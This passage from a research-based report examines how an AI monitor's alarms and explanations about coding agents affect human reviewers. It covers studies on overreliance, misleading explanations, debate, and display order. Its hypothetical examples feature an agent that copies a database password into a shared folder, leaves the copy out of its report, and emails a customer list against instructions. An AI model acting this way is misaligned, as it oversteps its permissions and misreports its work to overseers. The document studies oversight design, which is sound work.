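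Trust is an even less direct measure of whether an explanation works. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to each accept or reject nine proposed changes to open-source software, three with each of three displays.

| Display | Trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
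| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed explanations of specific lines | 3.99 | 77% |

Only the differences between the highest and lowest figures in each column were statistically significant. People gave the highest trust ratings to the detailed explanations but agreed with the AI most often when they saw only its reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives people more to object to. One participant, for example, rejected a recommendation because they thought the AI's reasoning contradicted it.

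That participant was wrong by the study's standard, because the AI's recommendation always matched the software project's real decision. Someone who agreed with the AI every time would have scored 100%, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch errors. A fault in the random assignment also made some code changes appear more often with one display than with another.

Many participants probably didn't read everything. The reasons and detailed explanations together averaged about 800 words per code change, which takes more than three minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Participants spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each of these changes, including time on the code.

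Some explanations don't help because people already do well without them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, by Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), 19 students judged whether a language model's answers to competition-style maths problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. Three language models judging the same answers improved from 55% to 85% when they saw the working. But they also reached 85% without the working when they could reason before judging, so it seems mainly to have saved them from solving the problems themselves.

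More encouragingly, people in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) made slightly better parole decisions when the AI's recommendations came with explanations about fairness, though the explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the benefit of AI support depends on the task. This may be partly because the AI's answers take more effort to check in some tasks than in others.

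### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept an AI's wrong answer have often made a choice, even if not a conscious one. Checking takes effort, and agreeing doesn't. In a simplified version of their account, a person checks when

q × B > k

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, B is the benefit of avoiding the mistake, and k is the cost of checking. An explanation can change the decision to check if it brings k below q × B. It makes no difference if checking was already cheap enough, or if it remains too expensive.

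Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this using mazes in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the highlighted line.

On small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, it reduced these errors and improved overall accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on medium-sized mazes too, so the account did not predict exactly how difficult a task had to be for the path to help.

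The form of the explanation also mattered. Some people saw the same path written as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right". The directions contained the information needed to find the error, but people had to match each word to a square in the maze. People given the directions did no better than those given only the AI's suggestion. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true error rate may not be zero.

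People also checked more carefully when correct answers paid more, accepting fewer of the AI's wrong exits at 50 cents per correct answer than at one cent. The AI was wrong on about a fifth of the mazes, so a reliable check was worth roughly 10 cents on average at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because a wrong exit always left a visible error in the path. An agent that copied a password, by contrast, can leave the same record whether its reason was good or bad. Any software that could turn the path blue at a wall could also have rejected the AI's answer automatically. A monitor's software can sometimes run a similar check, for example by marking any claim in the explanation that doesn't match the session record.

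The easy option for a reviewer may also differ from the one in the mazes, where the AI was usually right and it was easy to agree with it. When 86% of the alarms in a queue are false, the easy option is probably to close an alarm without looking. An explanation that makes checking quicker could reduce careless dismissals as well as careless confirmations.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. That would explain many of the disappointing results. For example, a paragraph about why a biography sounds like a professor's doesn't help a reader check the person's actual occupation.

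In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues (2026) had people judge factual claims with the help of an AI and let them choose whether to inspect the evidence. People inspected it less often when they had a written explanation, though they still turned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This saves a reviewer time when the explanation is sound, but a reviewer given a wrong but plausible explanation has less reason to open the evidence that would reveal the error.

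### The most an explanation could be worth

Guo and colleagues use decision theory to work out how much room there is for an explanation to help. They imagine a perfectly rational user who knows how every piece of information relates to the truth, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. They then compare two scores:

R(X) = average over cases of maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x]

R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

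Here a is the action, s is the truth about the case, x is the information available about it, and u is the payoff, or how good the action turns out to be. R(X) is the best score anyone can get by using all the information about each case, and R(∅) is the best score anyone can get by taking the same action in every case, such as confirming every alarm. Guo and colleagues call the difference, R(X) − R(∅), the theoretic value of explanation.

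Despite its name, this value doesn't depend on the particular explanation. Guo and colleagues define an explanation as something computed from the case information and the AI's prediction. A rational user who already has both learns nothing new from it, and they prove that it cannot improve that user's expected score. It helps real people because they overlook information or use it badly. Normally, the most it can do is help them use all the case information as well as the rational user would.

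The rational user could absorb a 40,000-word session instantly, while a reviewer has 12 minutes, so the explanation may have a large gap to fill. Guo and colleagues measure this gap as how much better the rational user could do with the full case information than with only people's unaided decisions. They compare it with the explanation's behavioural value, which is how much people's results improve when they get the explanation.

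The company can do the same calculation for its trial. Suppose a missed incident is ten times as bad as a false confirmation, and a reviewer who read the record perfectly would confirm 95% of true alarms and 5% of false ones.

| Policy | Cost per 100 alarms, in false confirmations |
|---|---|
| Confirm every alarm | 86 |
| Reviewers without an explanation | 51 |
| Reviewers told to confirm more readily | 41 |
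| Reviewers with an explanation | 38 |
| Perfect use of the record | 11 |

The best fixed policy is to confirm every alarm, which gives a loss of 86, compared with 140 for dismissing every alarm. The lowest achievable loss is 11, so the theoretic value, the most that reviewers could gain over the fixed policy, is about 75. Reviewers without an explanation already gain 35 of this, leaving about 39. Adding the explanation reduces the loss by about 12, nearly a third of what is left, but telling reviewers to confirm more readily would achieve about 10 of that. The explanation itself therefore adds only about 2, or 6% of the remaining possible improvement.

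Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. On their own, they were poor at this, and their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Explanations had plenty of room to help, and all three types did:

- Highlighting words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points.
- Showing similar reviews raised it by 8 points.
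- Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points.

Random highlights contain no useful information about a review, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with the explanations' content. People may have read more closely or trusted the AI more. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that explanations can increase accuracy just by making people follow an accurate AI more often. That would help the company little, because most of its alarms are false.

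In the other experiment, people decided whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. People could already judge most of these reviews on their own, and the explanations added little information beyond what their decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this before the experiment.

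The two experiments fit the verification-cost account fairly well, since explanations helped on the task that people found hard. But Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's claim that a useful explanation must let people verify the answer. A warning that the AI is unreliable on a certain kind of case can prompt people to rely on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't verify anything. For the credential alarm, a useful warning could be "this monitor often misjudges password copies in test code." Guo and colleagues are probably right that explanations can help in other ways, but verification is still a safer aim for a monitor, because the company can check whether a claim matches the record more easily than it can predict how a general impression will affect reviewers.

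The proof that explanations add nothing for a rational user applies only when the user already has the information behind them. If an investigating agent opens the shared folder and finds that 400 people can read the password, that new fact could improve even a perfectly rational reviewer's decision. The theoretical maximum must then account for this fact and anything the reviewer can learn by messaging the developer.

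Zhu and colleagues' results support this distinction. They tested ways of rewriting a language model's justifications so that readers could better tell right answers from wrong ones. Two methods that added information helped. For maths problems, the rewritten justification drew on the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, it included the results of outside fact-checking. Changing the style or adding wording that accurately expressed the model's confidence didn't help. The readers were language models, so the benefit to human reviewers is less certain.

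### What to put in the explanation

These findings favour a short explanation with three parts: a claim that the reviewer can check, the rule that the monitor thinks the agent broke, and the facts that would show the alarm to be wrong. For the credential session, with an invented company rule, it might read:

> At step 41, the agent copied the payments database password into a file in the shared folder, which 400 people can read. A company rule forbids agents from storing passwords outside the project unless the developer asks. This alarm is wrong if the developer asked for the copy or the password opens only a test database.

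This explanation takes about 15 seconds to read. The reviewer can use the linked evidence to check the copy and the folder's permissions, and knows what to ask the developer. Like the evidence panel, the explanation avoids interpretations the reviewer can't check, such as "covert".

The maze experiments are the best evidence for including a checkable claim. They also show that a checkable claim isn't useful if checking it takes too much work. The written directions contained everything people needed, but were too laborious to follow. Each factual claim should therefore link to its step in the record, as in the evidence panel.

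Stating the rule lets a reviewer judge what the agent did separately from whether it was allowed to do it. A general accusation combines the two questions. A reviewer may agree that the agent copied the password but know that the team has an exemption. Some indirect evidence suggests that this kind of background helps. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which 40 students evaluated loans with an AI's help. Students who also received relevant knowledge about lending relied less on the AI's incorrect predictions. A security rule could similarly help a reviewer who doesn't know the payment software rely less on a monitor's incorrect alarms.

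The last part repeats the panel's row on what would make the action innocent, and also reminds the reviewer that the monitor can be wrong. In another study reviewed by Romeo and Conti, Kupfer and others had 93 people select job candidates with an AI's help. Those who knew that the AI might make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and more thorough checking was associated with better decisions. Reminding people of their responsibility made no significant difference. Giving the reviewer a specific way to refute the alarm is likely to be more useful than a general warning.

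None of these experiments tested all three parts together on people reviewing alarms about AI agents, so the company should treat this format as a starting point. It could first run a pilot to find out which categories of alarm reviewers judge badly without an explanation. Guo and colleagues recommend a similar pilot so that designers can choose explanations that supply what people are missing. If reviewers already judge a category well from the instruction and the command, as they might when an agent deletes a folder the developer told it to keep, the company can leave the explanation out.

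## Guarding against explanations that persuade and are wrong

Suppose the developer in the credential session did ask for the password copy, in a separate chat, so that a colleague could run the same test. The monitor has no access to that chat, and it writes this explanation:

> At step 41, the agent copied the payments database password into a shared folder outside the project. At step 43, it reported that the test passed and did not mention the copy. It never deleted the file. The agent was keeping a way back into the database.

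The first three sentences are true and the fourth is false. A reviewer who clicks on steps 41 and 43 will find what the paragraph describes, and may think they have checked all of it. But the steps would look the same if the developer had asked for the copy.

The paragraph is fluent and full of real details, so it reads like the result of an investigation. It also gives the reviewer a story, which naturally leads them to look for more signs of secrecy. After finding a few, they may not message the developer, the one check that would reveal the mistake.

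### Why wrong explanations are hard to recognise

People who rely on an explanation may trust it almost equally whether it is right or wrong. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. People rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on. In about 65% of cases, they based it on the explanation.

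| Cases | Trust when the answer was right | Trust when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People relied on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| People relied on their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Hard questions | 4.52 | 4.72 |

Fan and colleagues found that on hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The most persuasive wrong explanations tended to combine citations or statistics with a neutral tone. A good monitor should write the same way, so a reviewer can't use style to tell right explanations from wrong ones. However, Fan and colleagues had discarded the least convincing wrong explanations beforehand, so a monitor's ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot. They also measured trust, not decisions.

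A misleading explanation can also make a true alarm look harmless. In *Grounded but Misleading*, An, Ng and colleagues (2026) took scam messages that a detector had correctly flagged and had a language model write explanations of the warnings. Some showed why the suspicious wording suggested a scam, while others cited the same wording but played it down. For example, one message said that a bank account had been suspended and demanded an immediate update. The misleading explanation suggested that this might be "a routine banking security procedure".

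Twenty-eight people gave the explanations 252 ratings on scales from 1 to 5. Explanations that kept the warning scored roughly 4.0 to 4.4 on most measures. Misleading explanations that cited the detector's evidence scored 3.00 for helpfulness and 3.14 for reasoning, but 3.66 for being grounded in the message. People noticed that something was wrong but gave these explanations some credit for citing evidence. An and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would have fallen for the scams.

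In the credential session, a similar explanation might be "The agent saved a file to a folder that its permissions allow it to use." This is accurate but could lead a reviewer to close a true alarm.

### Searching for agreement

Even a reviewer who investigates further may show confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that fits what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this tendency in 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read a language model's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

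People were more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. *Confirmation Bias*, the study's 2026 conference version, quotes one person who accepted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Finding no contradiction is weak evidence that the model is right if the search would probably have missed one. Suppose the model has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would reveal a contradiction for one in five wrong answers. Finding none should then raise the probability that the model is right only to 79%.

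Recchia and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to confirmation bias. Some of it may instead have come from reasonably deferring to a model that was usually right, since the questions were hard for non-specialists. A clearer test would have some people do the same research before seeing the model's answer. The study included a group without AI help, but it had only 10 members.

Half of the 106 freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which the same model had written to help people check its answer. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The lists were not very good. For the 12 questions that the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for suggestions the model had marked as high priority.

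A monitor that suggests how to check its own alarm could have the same weakness. If its explanation is that the agent was hiding something, it may suggest searching for other hidden files rather than for a request from the developer. The company's list of innocent explanations from past false alarms would be a safer source of checks.

### How much harm the explanation adds

An explanation normally comes with a verdict, and a wrong verdict misleads people even without an explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured the effect of each separately. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after an AI system labelled each headline true or false. Many of the labels were deliberately wrong. About half the people also saw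 an explanation of each label.

| Headline | Effect of a wrong label on the rating | Further effect of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False, labelled true | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True, labelled false | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The explanation contributed about 30% of the total shift in each case. It made a wrong label considerably more persuasive, but most of the harm came from the label.

Danry and colleagues report that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline were somewhat more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. They also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. That comparison may exaggerate the effect of deception, because people who already leaned towards the truth had less room to move in that direction.

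People did notice some faulty logic. When an explanation's facts did not support its conclusion, people believed false headlines less, by about 0.35 points, with no clear effect on true headlines. This is a reason to separate facts from conclusions on the display. In the credential explanation, a reviewer is more likely to notice that the fourth sentence doesn't follow from the first three if it is in a separate paragraph.

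Hospital clinicians were also misled mainly by the AI's verdict. In an experiment that Jabbour and others published in JAMA in 2023, 457 clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw explanations, which highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

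| AI support | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to 73.0% accuracy without AI. The explanations should have exposed the biased model, but the 2.3-point difference they made could easily be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient without pneumonia whose X-ray was highlighted well outside the lungs, on signs of age such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

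The Hospitalist reports that the loss of accuracy came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. The equivalent error for a reviewer is confirming a false alarm. The experiment shows that people can overlook an obviously bad reason when it comes with a verdict, but its explanations were pictures, so it doesn't show what effect a persuasive paragraph would have had.

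### Replacing prose with fixed fields

One remedy is to have the monitor fill in a form instead of writing a paragraph. For the credential session, the fields could be the action, the file's location, who can read it, the relevant rule, and whether the developer asked for the copy. The form would have no field for the claim that the agent was "keeping a way back".

Danry's results suggest that removing a wrong explanation might prevent about 30% of the total shift in belief. The alarm itself would still signal to the reviewer that something is wrong. None of these experiments compared a form with free prose, so the benefit to reviewers is a guess.

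Forms also have drawbacks. They can leave out correct explanations that would help the reviewer, as explanations may have helped the clinicians who used the ordinary model. Some misbehaviour is hard to describe in fields. If an agent split a password across three harmless-looking files, the reviewer would need a sentence connecting them. A field that reads "Authorised: no" is also misleading if the monitor only failed to find an authorisation, so the form should show the same search status as the evidence panel.

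A sensible compromise is to use a form for routine categories, such as copied passwords, and allow a few sentences for alarms that don't fit any of them.

### Checking each claim against the record

If the company keeps the prose, a second model could divide it into claims and compare each one with the session record. For the wrong explanation of the credential session, the result might be:

| Claim | Result |
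|---|---|
| The agent copied the password into a shared folder outside the project | Supported by step 41 |
| The agent's report left out the copy | Supported by step 43 |
| The agent never deleted the file | Supported up to the end of the session |
| The agent was keeping a way back into the database | The record does not settle this |

A display that summarised this as "3 of 4 claims supported" would make the explanation more persuasive, even though the unsupported claim is the accusation. It would be better to put that claim at the top, or to remove it before the reviewer sees the explanation.

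Claim checking should catch invented details, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the record, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong interpretation of real details. Most of the individual facts in An's misleading scam explanations would pass. A second model may also share the monitor's misreadings. When Sun and colleagues tested models on coding sessions, the models often had the evidence they needed and still misjudged what it meant.

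*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses how well a person can test an AI's claims step by step, using two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If the first rate is 20% and the second is 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time, and two independent checks of this quality at most 9% of the time.

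This check works only if a false claim can fail it. Rereading step 41, for example, can't test a claim about the agent's motive. So besides marking which claims are supported, the second model should state whether the evidence for each accusation fits an innocent explanation equally well.

### Showing an innocent reading beside the accusation

The company could also show reviewers the best case for the agent next to the case against it. Recchia and colleagues tested a similar idea in a smaller study of 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions. Everyone could chat with a language model before giving a final answer. Half first read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. The model had been asked the questions directly beforehand and had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

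People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who did not. The planned analysis found no clear benefit from the arguments. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have got by always accepting the model's direct answer.

An additional analysis found that people who had read arguments for both sides were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. They were also less willing to follow the model in general. The odds they gave its answer rose about threefold on average during the experiment, compared with fivefold for the others. Since the model was usually right, some of this caution was misplaced, and their stated probabilities were less accurate overall.

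The model had been wrong on 192 questions, and people across both groups got 72 of them right. In 20 of those 72, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people drew contradictory statements out of the model or pieced the answer together by asking it several questions. A monitor that stayed consistent while being wrong would give reviewers fewer such clues.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports similarly mixed results from experiments in which 80 people checked factual claims. People who read a language model's explanations worked faster than those who read search results and were about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Explanations that argued both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance but were not significantly better than search results alone. This suggests that an innocent reading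 of the flagged activity is useful to a reviewer alongside the linked evidence but can't replace it.

### Two models arguing opposite sides

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare this with a single adviser that argues for one answer. They make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debates about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single human advised them. Debate between AIs brought no clear benefit, as judges were right 78% of the time with it and 80% with a single AI adviser. The AI debaters quoted less than half as densely as the human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition.

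Debates between newer models have done better. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser. The benefit was clear among people with mainstream views about COVID-19, but among sceptics the gap between debate and adviser could have been due to chance.

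The single adviser was particularly harmful when it argued against people who had started with the right answer. They kept that answer in only 49% of those 140 sessions. Debate also produced more realistic confidence, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the truth (lower is better). Debate scored 0.231 and the single adviser 0.335, while answering "50%" every time would score 0.25.

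*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the latest human study, used debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Its five human experiments had 507 participants, who each judged one case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. Because the groups started about 10 points apart, the final gap of 9 points is a more cautious estimate of debate's benefit than the difference between the two changes. When the researchers combined several people's judgements in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

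| Study | Accuracy with both sides | Accuracy with one adviser | How often the adviser was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | 84% | 74% | Half the time |
| The same study, AI debaters | 78% | 80% | Half the time |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 60% | Half the time |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% | 49% | Half the time |
| Recchia and colleagues, smaller study | 73% | 69% | Three-quarters of the time |

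The last column matters because an adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to beat: someone who always agreed with it would score only 50%. Real systems choose the answer they rate as more probable, and people can do well by deferring to them. In their conference paper, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten a leading model that chose its own side. Carro's later study isn't such a test, because it assigned the adviser's side.

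Neither comparison quite matches the invented company's queue, where only 14% of alarms are real and a reviewer who always agreed with the monitor would be wrong about the other 86%. There are therefore more errors for a second side to correct than in Recchia's study, but the results can't show how many it would correct.

Debate's benefits may also depend on what the judge can read. Carro and colleagues note that earlier debates helped when the debaters had a source that the judge could not see. They also describe null results, including short debates that did not improve judges' accuracy on questions about stories. A reviewer can open the 40,000-word record but cannot read it all in 12 minutes, so debaters could help by finding the relevant passages. But in the credential session, the decisive fact is in another chat, so two models debating the session record cannot supply it.

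A full debate is also slow. Carro's debaters had three turns each of up to 100 words. Reading all of them would take about two and a half minutes, or nearly five hours a day across 116 alarms. Rahman's sessions, in which people could question the models, averaged about 11 minutes, which is nearly all the time a reviewer has for an alarm.

Showing the reviewer two short cases side by side, one for the alarm and one against, might provide much of the benefit of a full debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this "double consultancy" and compares it with debate to measure how much the rebuttals add. The company could run the same comparison with its own reviewers. Until it has a result, it could reasonably use short cases for most alarms and save full debates for the few where a mistake would be very serious.

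The company should not assume that another model can judge the debate in the reviewer's place. In one of Carro's set-ups, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that fall was not statistically significant.

### When a second side creates false doubt

A language model can write a plausible defence of almost anything. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to an outside address after the developer told it not to. A model required to give an innocent explanation might suggest that the agent misunderstood the instruction. This is possible, but if the display gives that explanation as much space as the accusation, the reviewer may doubt a correct alarm.

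Experiments with AI judges provide some evidence of this trade-off. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included tests in which the stronger model chose which answer to defend. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, adding an opponent made the judges more accurate when the stronger model was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Adding an opponent gave no consistent advantage overall. Recchia's own study did not find the same loss of accuracy among people when the model was right.

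Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many alarms are real. Let p be that share, ΔF the fall in the share of false alarms that reviewers confirm, and ΔH the fall in the share of true alarms that they confirm. Adding the innocent reading pays when

(1 − p) × ΔF × C(false confirmation) > p × ΔH × C(miss)

Suppose that with the monitor's explanation alone, reviewers confirm 85% of true alarms and 20% of false ones, as in the company's earlier trial. With an innocent reading beside it, they confirm 80% and 10%. Their d′ improves from 1.88 to 2.12, but they are also more reluctant to say "real". If a miss is ten times as bad as a false confirmation, the daily results are:

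| Band | True alarms lost | False confirmations avoided | Net benefit, in false confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (3% real) | 0.1 | 6.6 | +5.6 |
| Medium (15% real) | 0.25 | 2.8 | +0.3 |
| High (60% real) | 0.45 | 0.6 | −3.9 |

With these invented figures, showing the innocent reading helps overall when fewer than about 17% of alarms are real. It helps in the low band, makes little net difference in the medium band, and does harm in the high band. This assumes that reviewers react the same way in every band, which the company would have to test. If the pattern held, high-band alarms could keep a short statement of what would prove the alarm wrong and drop the paragraph arguing that it is wrong.

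The company can also reduce false doubt by requiring an innocent explanation to fit every recorded fact. The display should show whether anything supports the explanation, and the model should be free to answer "no innocent explanation fits the record". Where the company has enough past cases, the display could also show how often the same explanation turned out to be true. Otherwise, an explanation that is true for one in a hundred alarms can look as likely as one that is true for half of them.

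### A two-sided explanation for the credential session

The credential alarm is in the medium band, where the choice is close. The case for an innocent reading is stronger than average here, because developers often do ask for such copies. On the assumptions used earlier for the evidence panel, a thorough search would find a request in about half of medium-band alarms like this one. The explanation could read:

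| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Facts in the record | At step 41, the agent copied the payments database password into a shared folder that 400 people can read. Its report at step 43 does not mention the copy. |
| Case for misbehaviour | Company rules forbid storing passwords outside the project unless the developer asks. The developer's message at step 1 asks only for a fixed test. |
| Strongest innocent reading | The developer asked for the copy in another chat. A request turns up in about half of similar alarms. |
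| Support for the innocent reading | None in this session. Other chats not searched. |
| What would decide it | The developer's answer to "Did you ask the agent to put the database password in the shared folder?" |

This takes about half a minute to read. The facts come in a separate row because both readings have to account for them.

The question in the last row is worded to avoid leading the developer. A reviewer who asks "Do you know why the agent leaked the password?" is telling the developer that the agent leaked it. The question in the table can be answered yes or no, and it names the folder so the developer is less likely to confuse this copy with another one. If the answer is yes, the agent had permission to make the copy, but 400 people can still read a payments password, so someone should remove the file and change the password.

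## Choosing what the reviewer sees first

The company now has an evidence panel and a two-sided explanation for the credential session. If the reviewer sees both at once, the monitor's verdict (its category, confidence band and case for misbehaviour) may influence how they read the evidence. There are four main ways to order the display.

| Sequence | What happens with the credential alarm | Main risk |
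|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | The display opens with "Mishandled secret, medium" and the monitor's case | The reviewer reads the evidence as confirmation |
| Evidence first | The reviewer studies the panel, records a provisional judgement, then sees the verdict | The reviewer clings to a wrong first answer |
| Verdict on request | The reviewer works from the panel and can click to see the verdict | Reviewers who are confidently wrong never click |
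| Two reviewers | One sees the verdict, the other never does, and a third person settles disagreements | The review takes more than twice as long |

### What the reviewer knows before reading anything

None of these sequences can completely hide the monitor's result, because reviewers receive only the sessions it has flagged. A radiologist reading a routine screening scan, by contrast, has no reason to think that anyone has flagged it. A session that reaches the company's queue has about a 14% chance of involving misbehaviour, compared with one in 10,000 for sessions overall.

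The evidence panel reveals more, since one of its rows is labelled "Flagged action". The company could rename the row "Action to judge", but the steps selected for the panel would still point to the password copy. To avoid that, the company would have to give the reviewer the whole 40,000-word session. In practice, it can hide the category, the explanation and the band. Hiding the band matters most, because it would show whether the alarm has a 3% or a 60% chance of being real, which the reviewer can't tell from the alarm's arrival.

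### When the verdict comes first

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how a wrong verdict affects specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, beside each mammogram. The suggestion was correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

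| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but very experienced radiologists were less likely to follow a wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was, which is equivalent to confirming a false alarm.

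The drop of 37 to 60 percentage points probably overstates the effect of the suggestions. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI, so the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and that the 10 correct suggestions at the start served to establish its credibility. Training new reviewers only on alarms that turned out to be real would build the same kind of trust in the monitor.

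*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did include a comparison without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of ratings calling the scan unremarkable fell from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30 among inexperienced readers. It fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. Each group had only a few readers, but the pattern agrees with Dratsch's.

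Wrong marks do not always push people towards "yes". Taib and colleagues found that breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had missed them, but also cleared more of the healthy scans it had wrongly marked. Their median specificity on those scans rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie shows one such scan, on which the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Low scores may have reassured the readers, as a "3%" label might reassure a reviewer, but the readers had also seen every scan six weeks earlier, which might have helped them.

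An early verdict may also discourage people from admitting uncertainty. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people suspended judgement in about 35% of cases without AI advice and 1% with it. Offering money for accuracy raised the 1% to only 7%. "I don't know" is often the right answer for a reviewer, because it leads to a message to the developer.

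People are poor judges of how much an early verdict has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary of such reviews, in either order. The summary had more influence when people read it first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. People consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. The company therefore can't rely on its reviewers to say which order biases them less.

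### Making a judgement before seeing the verdict

Forensic science has a formal version of the evidence-first sequence, called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners assess the evidence before they see information that could bias them. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) recommends an expanded version for psychiatric assessments. It argues that experts need a procedure imposed from outside, because knowing about their own biases is not enough.

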